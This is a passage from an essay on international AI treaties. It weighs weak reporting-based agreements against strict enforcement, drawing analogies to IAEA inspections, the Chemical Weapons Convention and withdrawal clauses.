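All these measures depend on states agreeing to them. In August 2026, Siegler (2026) noted in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that no formal agreement to pause or slow AI development existed. The ideas then under discussion were a White House plan to vet leading models before wide release and a proposal by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis for a standards body to test them. Even the Council of Europe's undemanding convention has only one ratification. States would be much less likely to join a treaty that let foreign inspectors into data centres or let rivals switch off chips.

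On this view, a treaty should start with reporting, assistance and a committee that cannot impose penalties. Governments would get used to exchanging figures while engineers built the verification tools, which Harack and colleagues expect to take about five years, and stronger measures could follow. Nuclear inspections developed roughly like this. After Iraq's secret programme was discovered in 1991, the IAEA drew up the 1997 Additional Protocol, which gave inspectors wider access, and most states have since accepted it. But each state chose separately whether to accept it, and Iran applied it for a few years and then stopped, so the stricter rules did not constrain the state that most worried the inspectors.

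Strict terms also deter governments less than the argument implies. Nearly all governments accepted challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, though perhaps only because they did not expect anyone to request one.

States might accept strong enforcement more readily if they could leave easily. Finke recommends letting a party leave an AI agreement on four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about that long and members would need time to respond to a state outside the agreement. On the timetable above, however, State A could leave around day 120, two months before the committee received its file. The drafters would have to specify that a case already under way continues after withdrawal, as it generally does at the ICJ, and that the departing state must still submit the reports it missed.

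How long governments can take to strengthen a weak treaty depends on how soon they expect dangerous AI systems. A committee that teaches them to count training runs may be the right place to begin if they have ten years, but if they have only two, it might not agree on its rules of procedure in time.
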